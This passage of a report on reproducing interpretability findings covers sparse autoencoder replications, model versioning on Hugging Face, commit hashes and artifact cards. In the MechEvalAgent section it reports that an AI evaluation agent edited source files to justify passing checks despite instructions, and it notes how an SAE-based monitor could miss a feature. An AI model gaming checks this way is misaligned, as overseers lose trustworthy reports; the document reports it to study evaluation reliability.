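| First | k = 13 | about 11% | 17 of 22 |
| Repeat | k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Repeat | k = 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 of the 18 |

The abstract describes the 17 of 22, or 77%, as a share of features that passed the 0.9 threshold. That appears to be a mistake, since few features in that SAE passed and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as passing. The repeat used a stricter, deterministic version of the code, so training produced different weights. Bal says the exact counts changed but the finding held. But the share of features recovered by the k = 13 SAE went from about 11% to 82%, so the 77% is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

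The repeat run also revealed why a nearly perfect match can fail. Known features 1 and 8 pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE learned a single feature for the line they shared. Since SAE activations can't be negative, this feature was always active for known feature 1 and never for known feature 8. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted both as recovered. All five inactive matches in the repeat had this cause, and a signed cosine would have rejected them. (The MCC formula given earlier also ignores the sign.)

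Such a feature can still be useful for steering. Pushing it in the negative direction raised the output for known feature 8 about 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs. But a monitor that checked whether the same feature was active would never detect known feature 8. A replicator should therefore test detection and steering separately.

Bal then applied the method to the SAE in this report's example citation, Bloom's layer-8 SAE for GPT-2 small. There is no list of GPT-2's true features, so for each of 83 concepts he wrote 8 prompts with the concept and 8 without it, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Only seven concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven matches was never active. That is 14%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 58%. Bal also read the activations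 only at each prompt's last token, so a feature that responds to an earlier word would count as inactive.

One SAE feature, number 14149, was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether it represents something common to all eight or reflects a flaw in how he estimated the directions. A replicator who takes the nearest feature to each concept may therefore get one that doesn't correspond to any of them.

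### How to read a failed replication

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* is a useful example, although it uses concept vectors instead of SAE features. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had added a concept's direction to Claude's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four of his criteria, including naming the concept, on about 20% of trials. In the replication, Llama did not meet all four in any of 400 trials.

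The zero result by itself is consistent with three explanations. Lindsey's claim could be false. It could be true of Claude but not of Llama, which is the replicator's tentative view. Or the replication could be faulty, since it used a compressed 8-bit version of Llama with different injection code and tested only two concepts.

The most informative control is to run the replicator's code on the original artifact. If the effect appears there, the claim holds for that artifact and the code can detect it. The replicator also needs a positive control, a similar result that others have already established on the substitute. Together, the two controls separate the explanations:

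| New code on the original artifact | Known result on the substitute | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect appears | Reproduces | The claim is true of the original but not of the substitute |
| Effect appears | Fails | The substitute or its setup is faulty |
| No effect | Reproduces | The original claim is wrong, or depends on an unreported setting |
| No effect | Fails | The new code may be faulty, so the test is uninformative |

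A known result reproduced as a control should resemble the claim being tested. Good reconstruction is not enough to support a claim about one feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true features. For a causal claim about a token feature, reproducing a published ablation on the same SAE would be a better control.

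It is better to test a finding on several substitute SAEs than on one, because even a retrained SAE often lacks a particular feature. If the effect is missing from one SAE but present in four others trained on the same model, its absence is stronger evidence about that SAE than about the model. A successful replication also needs a control. Chanin cites evidence that random features can match trained SAEs on automatic labelling, probing and causal editing, so a feature that passes one of these tests should also outperform a random direction on it.

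The Llama experiment had a partial positive control. At higher strengths, the model reliably named the injected concept, though in nonsensical text, so the injection was reaching the model with the right content. That makes a complete failure of the code unlikely, but it doesn't rule out damage from the 8-bit weights. Running the code on Claude would settle more, but only someone at Anthropic could do that because Claude's weights are private. A company with a private model could make replication easier by repeating its experiment on a public model and releasing the code, so that outsiders have a known result to reproduce first.

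## Do model hubs and code repositories record enough to repeat a finding?

To run a control on the original artifact, a replicator needs the exact files behind the published result. Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository, so those files are often still available. Finding out which version a paper used is harder, because papers and loading scripts often don't record it.

### Branches, tags and commit hashes

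A Hugging Face repository is a Git repository, which tracks changes to files. Each upload or edit creates a commit, which is a snapshot of the files. Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash computed from the commit's contents and history. Changing any file produces a different hash, so a given hash always refers to the same files. Weight files are too large for Git to handle well, so the commit holds only a short pointer with the file's size and checksum, and Hugging Face stores the file separately.

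Branches and tags are names for commits. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the company's download library keeps a small text file for each name, containing the hash of the commit that the name pointed to at the latest download.

| Revision | Example | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | `main` | With every new commit to that branch |
| Tag | `v1.0` | When the repository's owner moves or deletes it |
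| Commit hash | `894a9adde21d…` | Never, though the files can disappear |

Tags are mostly permanent, but they can be moved or deleted. In *Mutating the "Immutable"*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026) compared successive archived copies of millions of public code repositories. They found a moved or deleted tag in 188,713 of them, or 0.41% of those with tags and at least two copies. Most of the changes were deletions, which at least cause an error, but 626,008 were moves, and 68% of these changed the files that the tag led to. In March 2025, an attack redirected 346 existing version tags in one repository to the same malicious commit. These figures are for code, and tags on Hugging Face may move more or less often.

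### What a loading call fetches

The simplest way to download a file from Hugging Face gives only the repository and the file name:

`hf_hub_download(repo_id="lysandre/arxiv-nlp", filename="config.json")`

A download call that doesn't specify a revision fetches the latest version on `main`, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. Suppose a researcher runs such a call on Monday, when `main` points to commit `aaaaaa` (a shortened example hash from Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*). On Tuesday the owner edits the repository, and `main` moves to `bbbbbb`. A colleague who runs the same call on Wednesday gets the file from `bbbbbb`, with no warning. Adding `revision="main"` makes no difference, but using the full hash of Monday's commit as the revision gets Monday's file on both days.

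Two versions of a model repository may contain identical weight files, because the edit between them could have been a spelling correction in the model card. Comparing the checksums in the two versions' pointer files shows whether the weight file changed, but a new checksum doesn't prove that the weights themselves have different values. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* includes the history of a 440 MB weight file whose checksum changed in a commit described as "Update LayerNorm tensor names to weight and bias". The file's size stayed the same, and the owner had apparently only renamed tensors.

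A researcher who forgot to record a commit hash can often recover it. The download library stores each commit it fetches in a separate folder named after the hash, and that folder may still be on the machine that ran the experiment. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, also identifies the exact commit when it loads a model. A forum reply in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* distinguishes this value, `_commit_hash`, from the `revision` the user requested. Saving `_commit_hash` with the results would spare replicators from having to work out which model was used, as they must with "Pythia-800M".

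Citing a commit hash doesn't guarantee that the files will still exist. An owner can permanently delete a large file, and older commits that point to it then no longer load properly. An owner can also squash the repository, which replaces its whole history with a single commit and breaks every earlier citation by hash. Hugging Face suggests squashing when a history gets very large or to free storage space.

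Many projects don't fix the version of every model they use. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) scanned 200 open-source Python projects that use language models. In 72 of them (36%), the scanner found at least one model requested by a name that can later point to a different version. The count covers commercial services such as OpenAI's as well as model hubs. The team checked 23 detections by hand and found 22 correct, but didn't measure how many cases the scanner missed, so the true share could be higher.

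Bandit, a security checker for Python code, has a test called *B615* that flags Hugging Face downloads without a commit hash, including those that specify a tag such as `v1.0.0`. The test is meant to stop an attacker from swapping the files, but running it before publication also helps replicators. All the calls it lists as unsafe belong to Hugging Face's own libraries, so a script that loads an SAE through SAELens may get no warning.

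### Version numbers in model names

A missing hash would matter less if owners gave a model a new name whenever they changed its weights. The largest study of this question is by Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*. They started with 196,211 language models on the site in March 2024 and kept 52,227 whose base model and size they could identify. Their main figures have different denominators:

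| Finding | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Naming patterns | 148 | 384 names, read by hand |
| Models with a version number in the name | 3,471 (6.6%) | 52,227 models |
| Changes to weight files | 524,419 (40.9%) | 1,282,874 changes to files of all kinds |

A naming pattern here is a combination of elements, such as the identifier followed by a size in `automerger/Experiment27-7B`. The most common pattern, an identifier alone, accounted for only 18% of the 384 names. Each name came from a different owner, and a larger sample would almost certainly have contained more patterns.

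The script that counted version numbers searched for a "v" followed by digits, so it would have missed the "1.1" in `ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1`. It probably missed few, since only about 5% of the names read by hand had a version number. A version number also gives little idea of what changed. Major versions, such as v2, had an average of 31 differences from their predecessors and minor ones, such as v1.1, had 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly.

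Ajibode and colleagues say in their abstract that 40.87% of changes to weight files don't appear in names or documentation, but according to their results section, 40.87% is the share of all file changes that affected weight files. They also compare the 524,419 weight-file changes with the 3,471 names that have version numbers, and conclude that names reflect only 0.66% of the changes. That exaggerates the problem, because one new version can count as several changes when a large model is split across files or the owner stores the same weights in two formats. Relabelling the contents of a file also counts as a change, because it alters the checksum. The number of times an owner silently replaced a model with a different one is unknown, but must be much lower than 524,419.

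Ajibode and colleagues also found that many owners put each new version in a new repository, a practice the researchers regard as an obstacle to tracking versions. It does make the latest model harder to find, but it helps replicators because the old name still leads to the old weights. EleutherAI would have done less damage if it had given the retrained Pythia models new names from the start instead of overwriting the old ones.

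These figures are more representative of the wider site than of the models in interpretability papers, because the study left out 1,497 models that require the owner's permission to download. That restriction applied to the base models of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, families that interpretability researchers use heavily.

### How much do model cards document?

Newer counts cover documentation instead of version numbers. Ajibode and colleagues found that 33% of language models had no model card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found almost the same share on a much larger site, where 32.96% of about 1.86 million models had no card. Half of the site's 1.25 million cards had fewer than about 240 words.

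*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined 97,940 AI bills of materials generated from Hugging Face repositories. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a model consists of and where it came from. Required fields and basic facts about the model were mostly present, but the section for model-card documentation was on average only 19.51% complete.

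Even a complete model card would not identify the weights used in a paper, because the card describes the repository as its owner last left it, and the paper may have used an earlier version.

### From the paper to the model

Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, started with papers and asked whether a digital library could identify, cite and preserve the models they describe. They focused on compact models and models derived from others, such as adapters (small sets of added weights), merged models and quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely. In May 2026 they collected records of 191,375 Hugging Face repositories through targeted searches. They also assembled 2,729 paper records and kept the 2,214 that were mainly about a compact or derived model.

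Each paper received three scores. The first was for evidence about the upstream model, the one it derives from, with 2 points for a recognised model family and 3 for an explicit upstream model. The second was for released material, with 2 points for code or a training recipe, 3 for an asset such as weights or data, and 4 for several assets or a full recipe. The third was for direct links between the paper and a repository. The share of papers fell quickly as the requirements rose:

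| Requirement | Papers | Share of 2,214 |
|---|---|---|
| Any useful evidence | 2,008 | 90.7% |
| Upstream family, and at least code or a recipe | 401 | 18.1% |
| The same, plus a direct link | 400 | 18.1% |
| Upstream family, weights or another asset, and a link | 136 | 6.1% |
| Upstream family, several assets or a full recipe, and a link | 50 | 2.3% |

The drop from 401 to 136 is almost entirely due to papers that released code or a recipe but no weights or data. The table understates the problem with links, because a link to code is enough to meet the link requirement. Lu and colleagues could match only 124 papers to a Hugging Face model repository, so at least 12 of the 136 must have passed without one.

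Repeating an interpretability finding also requires knowing more than the model's upstream family. "Gemma 2" covers several sizes, each with a base and a chat version, and an SAE or steering vector belongs to one of them. A member of the team checked 200 papers by hand and found that 79% had enough evidence to place the model in a family, but only 28% clearly identified a single main upstream family.

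Lu and colleagues measured visible evidence and didn't try to run anything. One person judged each item in the hand checks. The repositories came from searches, so they aren't a random sample of the site. The categories didn't include SAEs, which depend on an upstream model much as adapters do. No score required a commit hash, so even the 50 papers in the last row may not identify the exact weights.

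### Reading one SAE card

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* card covers a set of SAEs trained on Gemma 3 4B IT, an instruction-tuned model with four billion parameters. In many ways it is a good card. It explains what each folder contains and which parts and depths of the model the SAEs read from. It lists four widths, from 16,000 to a million features, and gives the L0 ranges for the labels "small", "medium" and "large". It recommends a medium L0 and a width of 64,000 or 256,000 for most purposes, refers readers to each SAE's configuration file for its exact L0, and names a contact.

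The card also names the wrong model in an example. It correctly introduces the SAEs as trained on the 4B instruction-tuned model, but then describes a `resid_post` folder containing SAEs trained on `gemma-v3-270m-pt`. Both the size and the type are wrong, since "pt" means pretrained. The wrong size is fairly harmless. The 270M model's activations have 640 entries per token and the 4B model's have 2,560, so anyone who attached the SAE to the smaller model would get an error. The wrong type is riskier, because a reader who noticed only the wrong size would load the pretrained 4B model. Its activations fit the SAE, so the reader would get plausible features from a model the SAE wasn't trained on.

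The sample code has problems too. It loads the SAE `layer_12_width_16k_l0_small` from the release `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, and it still unpacks the three return values that SAELens deprecated in version 6. Hugging Face's generic sample code for SAELens, on the same page, also unpacks three values.

The layer number looks like a more serious mistake. According to the card, `resid_post` has SAEs at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so these should be close to layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, and layer 12 should not be among them. In the 18-layer 270M model, layer 12 is about 65% of the way through. Google probably wrote the card for the 270M model first and missed a few details when adapting it. Another folder, `resid_post_all`, covers every layer, so it should include an SAE for layer 12 of the 4B model.

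The call also works only if the SAELens registry lists the release under exactly this name, which a reader should check. If it doesn't, the call will probably raise an error rather than load the wrong SAE, because the name lacks the owner that a Hugging Face address needs.

The 270M sentence and the old call were still on the card in August 2026. The suite's landing page, *Gemma Scope*, still refers to activations "inside Gemma 2 models" when describing SAEs for Gemma 3. These errors are small, but a well-funded team made them in a major release, and smaller groups can hardly be expected to do better by hand. A script could catch most of these errors by running each card's sample code and comparing the model names in the text with the configuration files.

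### Running the code: MechEvalAgent

*The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, a system that uses an AI coding agent to evaluate interpretability papers and their code. It checks whether the claims match the evidence, whether the code runs and gives the reported results, and whether the findings extend to new models or data. Each check is marked pass or fail. The agent that repeats the experiment has no access to the original report, so it can't copy the expected numbers.

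The test set had 30 projects: ten in which an AI research agent had tried to replicate a known result, ten in which it had worked on an open question, and ten repositories written by people. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and a check counted as passed only if it passed in all three runs. Human experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project to work through the same checklists. MechEvalAgent typically took under half an hour for the AI-generated projects and about an hour for the human-written ones.

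More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check on whether the claims matched the evidence. MechEvalAgent agreed with the human experts on over 80% of checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts identified, plus 51 they had missed.

One of the 51 explains why the correlation in the acronym study came out as 0.72 instead of 0.66. The original code calculated it on only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention, while MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset. In a project on how models represent uncertainty, the human experts criticised an unexplained switch to GPT-2 Medium. MechEvalAgent found the reason in the code, which loaded GPT-2 Medium whenever the intended model failed to load. With a fallback like this, renaming the intended model could make the experiment run on a different model instead of stopping.

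Some repositories were incomplete. One, for a method of erasing concepts from a model, lacked the scripts for two experiments in its paper. Another contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket.

The team measured how much running the code contributed by testing one version that could read the repository but not run it, and another that was given only the report. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, largely because both versions marked too many checks as failed.

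Some of the 51 extra failures may not be errors, because they come from different readings of the checklist. For example, MechEvalAgent marked repeated blocks of code as redundant when they ran on different inputs, and the human experts usually didn't. Requiring all three runs to pass also makes failures more common. Only one expert examined each project, so there is no measure of how often two experts would have agreed. The three experts, who co-wrote the paper, rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but a neutral panel might have rated them lower.

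In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team mostly solved the problem by restricting the agent's file access and tracking changes. The agent also missed 20 failures that people caught. One was a score of +0.13 that was reported as an average over several tasks but came from only one.

### Predicting problems without running the code: ReproRepo

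Running machine-learning code can require expensive hardware and large downloads. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, tested how well an AI agent can find reproducibility problems just by reading, without running the code. As evidence of real problems, they collected 7,553 reproducibility-related GitHub issues, which are public reports that users file when something in a repository doesn't work. The issues came from the repositories of 1,149 machine-learning papers presented at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026.

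An agent received the paper and a copy of the code, but not the issues, the Git history or internet access. For issues since closed, the copy dated from just before the user reported the problem. The agent listed the problems a user would probably run into, most likely first. A language model then compared the first ten with the hidden issues. It counted a match as exact if the agent had identified essentially the same problem and trigger, and as related if, for example, the prediction and the issue both concerned missing checkpoints but not the same ones.

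The best of four agents was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. These are its results for the 280 ICLR papers:

| Match | Issues found | Papers with at least one issue found | Papers with every issue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 25.4% | 59.7% | 34.8% |
| Exact or related | 58.1% | 89.7% | 65.6% |

The headline figure of about 90% is the most generous of the six, because an agent that lists ten common problems, such as missing files or unspecified package versions, will often come close to something a user reported. The 25.4% is more informative for someone who has to fix the repository. Still, a run cost only $1.26 on average, and most matches came from the first four problems on the list. Giving the agent the paper along with the code raised the share of papers with at least one exact match from 50.7% to 59.7%, which suggests that some problems become clear only when the code is compared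 with the paper.

Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3.5% for this agent. They took closed issues with a known fix, gave the agent the repaired code and checked whether it still reported the old problem, so the rate isn't the share of all its warnings that were wrong. They also checked 89 papers whose single reported issue didn't match the agent's top finding, and found concrete evidence in the repository for every one of those findings. That is reassuring, but they were looking for plausible problems and didn't confirm that any of them would stop a replication.

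GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so it graded its own output as well as that of the other systems. Every paper in the study had at least one reported issue, so the results don't show how the agent would perform on a repository with no serious problems.

The agents were best at spotting setups that don't match the paper and code that crashes immediately. They were worse at spotting crashes late in a run and code that finishes but gives the wrong number. In interpretability, a wrong number can come from a missing rescaling factor or from giving centred activations to an SAE designed for raw ones. The repository may look correct in these cases, because the fault is in how the code, the library and the downloaded weights work together.

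MechEvalAgent did badly when it couldn't run code, but this is compatible with ReproRepo's results because MechEvalAgent had to give a verdict on every check, while ReproRepo's agents could choose the ten problems they thought most likely. Reading the code takes little effort and helps find places to look, but running it is still necessary to decide whether a result holds.

Even a successful run applies only to the files the code loaded that day, which the owner may since have replaced. ReproRepo's agents had no internet access, so they couldn't compare the model named in the code with its history on Hugging Face. But they could have noticed that the loading call had no commit hash, which is much easier to check than whether the science is right.

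## What should an artifact card and a version identifier contain?

To repeat a finding, a replicator needs a precise identifier for each artifact and a short description of how to use it. A commit hash in a loading call fixes which files a script downloads, but the replicator also needs to know whether to centre the activations, how long the training passages were and which version of the loader worked. Researchers have designed several standard descriptions, called cards, for models, datasets and computing runs.

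### Cards for models, datasets and runs

*Datasheets for Datasets* and *Model Cards*, two proposals from the late 2010s, set the pattern for documenting artifacts. According to *ProvCards* (Auge, Holitschke and Klettke, 2026), such documents usually cover intended use, composition, how the artifact was made, evaluation, limitations, licensing and ethical considerations. This helps readers decide whether to use a model, but a replicator is more interested in a particular run, including the files it loaded, the software versions and the settings.

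*Workflow Cards* (2026) proposes a card for each run itself, which never changes afterwards. The template goes from a plain description to the inputs and outputs of each stage. A tilde marks any value that nobody recorded, so readers can tell a missing value from one that doesn't apply.

The template's required fields are less suited to replication. It requires the code repository and branch but makes the commit hash optional, even though the code on a branch changes with every commit. It also makes random seeds optional and only suggests checksums, under "additional metadata". In the paper's example card, for a climate forecast, the repository and commit entries both read "private".

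That example also shows why a card should include measured values as well as prose. The card describes a fine-tuned climate model that produces a week of forecasts in 28 steps, but it lists the model file at 1,965 bytes and the forecast at 1,500 bytes, or about 54 bytes per step. Files that small are probably stand-ins, yet the card's comments explain the tiny output as if it were normal.

*Workflow Cards* tested its template by having a language model answer 33 questions about five fine-tuning projects. The average score was 0.611 out of 1 with every card available and 0.265 without the Workflow Card. No public Workflow Cards existed, so another language model had invented the details of each run. The result shows that the template can hold information that model and data cards leave out, but not that people would fill it in correctly. A second test used real records from one climate workflow.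 Answers based on the card scored about 0.87, compared with 0.45 when the model had to query a database of the same records.

Auge and colleagues use smaller units, with a separate card for each dataset, script or person and links between them. If a file changes, it gets a new card and the old card stays unchanged. The cards for their two-step weather workflow total only 6 kB.

Every ProvCard must have an identifier, a location, a name and a type, and a file's card must also give its format and size. EleutherAI retrained Pythia-1B but kept its name, address and parameter count, so these fields could easily have stayed the same unless EleutherAI had also issued a new identifier. Auge and colleagues also assume that cards about the same object use compatible identifiers, and they leave conflicts for others to resolve. Resolving such conflicts is a large part of identifying an SAE that has different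 names on SAELens, Neuronpedia and Hugging Face.

### What people publish with autoencoders now

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have adopted a card standard for SAEs, probes or steering vectors, and developers write whatever they think is useful. *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, the card of a demonstration upload, has two SAE IDs and a loading call. *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* describes an SAE from July 2026 in one dense paragraph that gives the model, layer, width, number of active features, learning rate, training tokens and several quality scores. It omits the seed, the passage length and the model's revision, and it seems to credit the training library to the wrong group. Hugging Face warns that the card's machine-readable metadata is empty or missing, so software can't easily find even the details the card does give.

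Some related documents resemble such a standard but do not replace it. The "feature cards" in *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), an atlas of features from a model of disease histories, describe individual features, not the SAE file they come from. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) has a checklist for steering vectors, which includes checking whether the vector does more than push the model towards one answer label. Passing these checks does not ensure that anyone can find the vector a year later.

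Submission checklists are equally imprecise about which version of an artifact they cover. The one in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes an item on documenting new assets "via structured templates" but doesn't specify a template. The paper's answer is "Yes", followed by a list of training configurations, usage instructions, licences and known limitations. These are all useful, but a developer could provide them and later replace the weights without making the answer false.

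### Names, versions, hashes and DOIs

A card should use several identifiers, because each kind fails in a different way.

| Identifier | What it fixes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Nothing permanently | The owner reuses it, or a library points it somewhere else |
| Semantic version, such as 2.1.0 | The owner's judgement of how much changed | The owner forgets to raise it, or moves the tag |
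| Commit hash | Every file in a repository at one moment | The owner deletes files or squashes the history |
| Content hash | The exact bytes of one file, wherever it is stored | It can't locate the file, and it changes if someone converts the format |
| DOI | A registered record with a web page | The page may lead to newer files, or to a whole collection |

Names are the easiest identifiers to remember but the least reliable. Neuronpedia's format for SAE names has no place for a version. The person who added Bloom's SAEs to Neuronpedia improvised the name RES-JB because they didn't know how to cite him, as they explained in a comment on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. They also planned to "re-generate/upload all layers" once he had improved the SAEs. If they had done so under the same name, the page for feature 18262 would probably now show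 an unrelated feature.

A commit hash is the most practical identifier for downloading. It should be the full 40 characters, because Hugging Face's download function doesn't accept the seven-character short form that many papers print. But the hash is specific to one repository, so if someone copies the SAE to another site, the copy gets a different hash even though the file is the same.

A content hash solves that problem. The usual choice, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different result. This can be too strict, as with the weight file whose tensors were renamed. A better hash for SAEs would cover only the parameter values, with the matrices in an agreed order and number format. It would stay the same if someone repackaged the file but change if they shuffled the features.

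Exact matching suits weights, which a replicator downloads, but results that a replicator recalculates should have a stated tolerance, preferably chosen before anyone sees the differences. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reran another group's released analysis and required all six tables to match byte for byte. Two tables failed, apparently because of a different version of the Python interpreter, although the largest numerical difference was only about 10⁻¹⁵.

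A DOI (digital object identifier) is the kind of permanent reference that journals use for articles. Hugging Face has let owners create DOIs for repositories since 2022. A DOI helps people give credit and discourages casual deletion, but it isn't computed from the files, so it can't be used to verify a download. Some archives issue a DOI for each version and another for the whole series. The series DOI leads to the newest version, so a replicator needs the DOI of the exact version.

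A citation of feature 18262 could therefore give the familiar name and a version number for readers, a commit hash for downloading and a content hash for checking. The language model needs its own commit hash, because the SAE's hash doesn't identify which model's activations to feed it.

### When should the version number change?

In software, semantic versioning uses a major version (2.0.0) for changes that break existing code, a minor one (1.1.0) for additions and a patch (1.0.1) for bug fixes. Applying these rules literally to SAEs would be misleading. If a developer fixes a bug in the training code and retrains an SAE with the same shape, existing scripts still run, so the new SAE would count as a patch. But its feature numbers no longer refer to the same features, so earlier citations of those numbers don't apply to it.

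A rule for SAEs should instead depend on whether old feature citations still hold:

- **Major version:** any change to the weights or the order of the features, or to a setting that alters the activations.
- **Minor version:** an addition that leaves existing features alone, such as an SAE for another layer or a new set of statistics.
- **Patch:** a correction to the documentation, or a new file format containing exactly the same numbers.

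| Change to the layer-8 SAE | New version of the SAE |
|---|---|
| Someone corrects the label of feature 18262 | None, but the set of labels gets a new version |
| SAELens fixes its loader | None, but the library's version changes |
| The owner corrects a scaling setting in the configuration file | Major |
| The owner repackages the same numbers | Patch |
| The owner puts the features in a different order | Major |
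| The owner retrains the SAE | Major |

Correcting a feature's label doesn't change the SAE's weights, so the SAE keeps its version number. But a paper that relied on the old label for feature 18262 may now be wrong, and readers can't tell this from the SAE's version number. Labels therefore need their own version numbers, and a paper should quote the label it used and name the model that wrote it.

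SAELens 6.12.3 fixed its loader's conversion of older TopK SAEs. The owners of those SAEs may not have known about the fix, so it would make little sense to ask them for a new version, and the rule doesn't cover this case by itself. Every result should also record the loader's version, and the card should include some known activations that a user can try to reproduce.

**A retrained SAE** always gets a new major version, however similar its reconstruction quality. However, "2.0.0" sounds like an improved edition, so readers may expect feature 18262 to be a better version of the old feature 18262. Developers could discourage this by publishing a table that lists each old feature's closest match in the new SAE and the similarity between them, or "none" where there is no good match. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026), a study of how language models compress text, includes an old-to-new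 record of its own revisions. When a developer trains several SAEs that differ only by seed, separate names are clearer than version numbers, because none of the SAEs replaces the others.

An owner can still forget the rule, as people do with software. An upload tool could enforce most of it by comparing the old and new weights and rejecting a minor or patch version if any weight had changed.

### A card for the layer-8 GPT-2 autoencoder

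The card below describes the SAE in the example citation. Its information comes only from Bloom's release post and the comments under it, and a tilde marks anything they don't record.

| Field | Entry | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | ~ | |
| Commit hash and content hash | ~ | |
| Author and date | Joseph Bloom, February 2024 | Post |
| Language model | GPT-2 small | Post |
| Revision of the model | ~ | |
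| Hook point | Residual stream entering block 8 | Comments |
| Weight processing | ~ | |
| Number of features | 24,576 (32 × 768) | Post |
| Decoder bias | Subtracted before encoding, added back after decoding | Comments |
| Training text | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText | Post |
| Passage length | 128 tokens | Comments |
| Learning rate and L1 coefficient | 0.0004 and 0.00008 | Post |
| Seed | ~ | |
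| Version of the training code | ~ | |
| L0 | 65.47 | Post |
| Variance explained | 92.57% | Post |
| Spliced loss | 3.45, against 3.3 for the unmodified model | Post |
| Amount of text behind these statistics | ~ | |
| Known faults | Ghost gradients didn't work as intended | Post |
| Known limits | Reconstruction gets worse beyond 128 tokens | Comments |
| Example activations for testing | ~ | |

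This release was well documented by the standards of early 2024, but its card has plenty of information about how well the SAE works and almost none that would identify the file. The post's suggested citation gives the author, title, year and web address, so a paper that follows it exactly still won't specify which weights it used.

The passage length is in the comments only because of the dispute over the spliced loss. If the post had given the length, that dispute would probably have taken minutes to resolve.

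Some of the blanks are easy to fill now. Anyone can compute the file's content hash, but a hash computed in 2026 can't prove that people downloaded the same file in 2024. The repository's history is better evidence of that. Running the SAE on centred and uncentred activations should show which weight processing was used. The seed may no longer be recoverable from public records, but it matters least because the trained weights are available, and rerunning the training with the same seed on different hardware might not reproduce them.

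The example activations would be the most useful addition. For a passage of ten tokens, an SAE with an L0 of 65 has about 650 nonzero activations, and storing the index and value of each takes roughly 5 kB. A user would load the model and the SAE, run the passage and compare the results with the stored values. This would immediately reveal a wrong hook point, missing centring, a skipped bias or a wrong scale factor. At least one long passage should also be included, because a short one can't reveal a problem that begins after token 128.

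A card for a probe would replace the feature count with the labelled examples and the decision threshold. A card for a steering vector would need the layer, the prompts used to create the vector, and an exact definition of its strength. Both could use the same fields for the model, the hook point and the test activations.

### Pinning in recent papers

Some papers already record much of this. The code released with *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) pins every model, SAE, tokenizer, dataset and library to one exact version, and the paper describes how the code treats the decoder bias. The paper still relies on each public SAE's card to identify the model to run it on, and a card can name the wrong model, as Google's Gemma Scope 2 card did.

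In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) promise a similar release for their work on SAE-based safety interventions. Their availability statement lists SAELens 6.44.2, the exact revisions or hashes of the models and SAEs, the settings used to compress the largest model, and the code commit behind every run. They plan to publish scores for each example and identify prompts by hashes, but withhold the harmful text the models generated, which is a sensible way to make safety experiments checkable without spreading dangerous material. At the time of the paper, in July 2026, the team had not yet released the files, and readers had to ask for them.

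By contrast, the table of public SAEs in Mei and Ma lists each SAE's model, layers, name, width, hook point and type, but has no column for revisions. It does mark missing sparsity values as "n.r."

Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict when image classifiers make mistakes. Their paper, *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, documents its versions more thoroughly than most. Its appendix lists 14 Git commits in one table and five SHA-256 digests in another. The numerical results and the interpretation are in separate commits, so a reader can see whether the numbers changed after the team drew conclusions from them.

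The team's records also show that such checks can catch duplicate models. Two training runs that should have differed produced byte-identical weights, so the team removed the duplicate and trained a replacement. Without that discovery, the paper would have counted one model as two independent runs that agreed.

Their system also had gaps. Four of 13 stored data files had no entry in the older list of hashes, so the team doesn't claim those files never changed. Some result files didn't record which version of the code had produced them, so the team had to work it out from the computer cluster's logs. Writing the code's commit hash into every result file would have avoided that.

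Hashes are less helpful when a team wants to explain why a conclusion changed. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that detect unsafe requests to models that process images and text. The paper's code stored the train/test split in two lists, one twice as long as the other, and some scripts paired the lists entry by entry. Python stopped at the end of the shorter list without raising an error, so the scripts gave most rows another row's train/test assignment.

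Fixing the bug changed the numbers only modestly but reversed the paper's central conclusion about how the probes compare with asking the model to check each request. The bug was found because a second, independent program gave different results from the first. The old tables couldn't have revealed it, but keeping them let the team see that the fix had reversed the result, and lets readers follow what happened. If the team had deleted them, the revision would have looked like a simple change of mind.

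### Objections to cards and hashes

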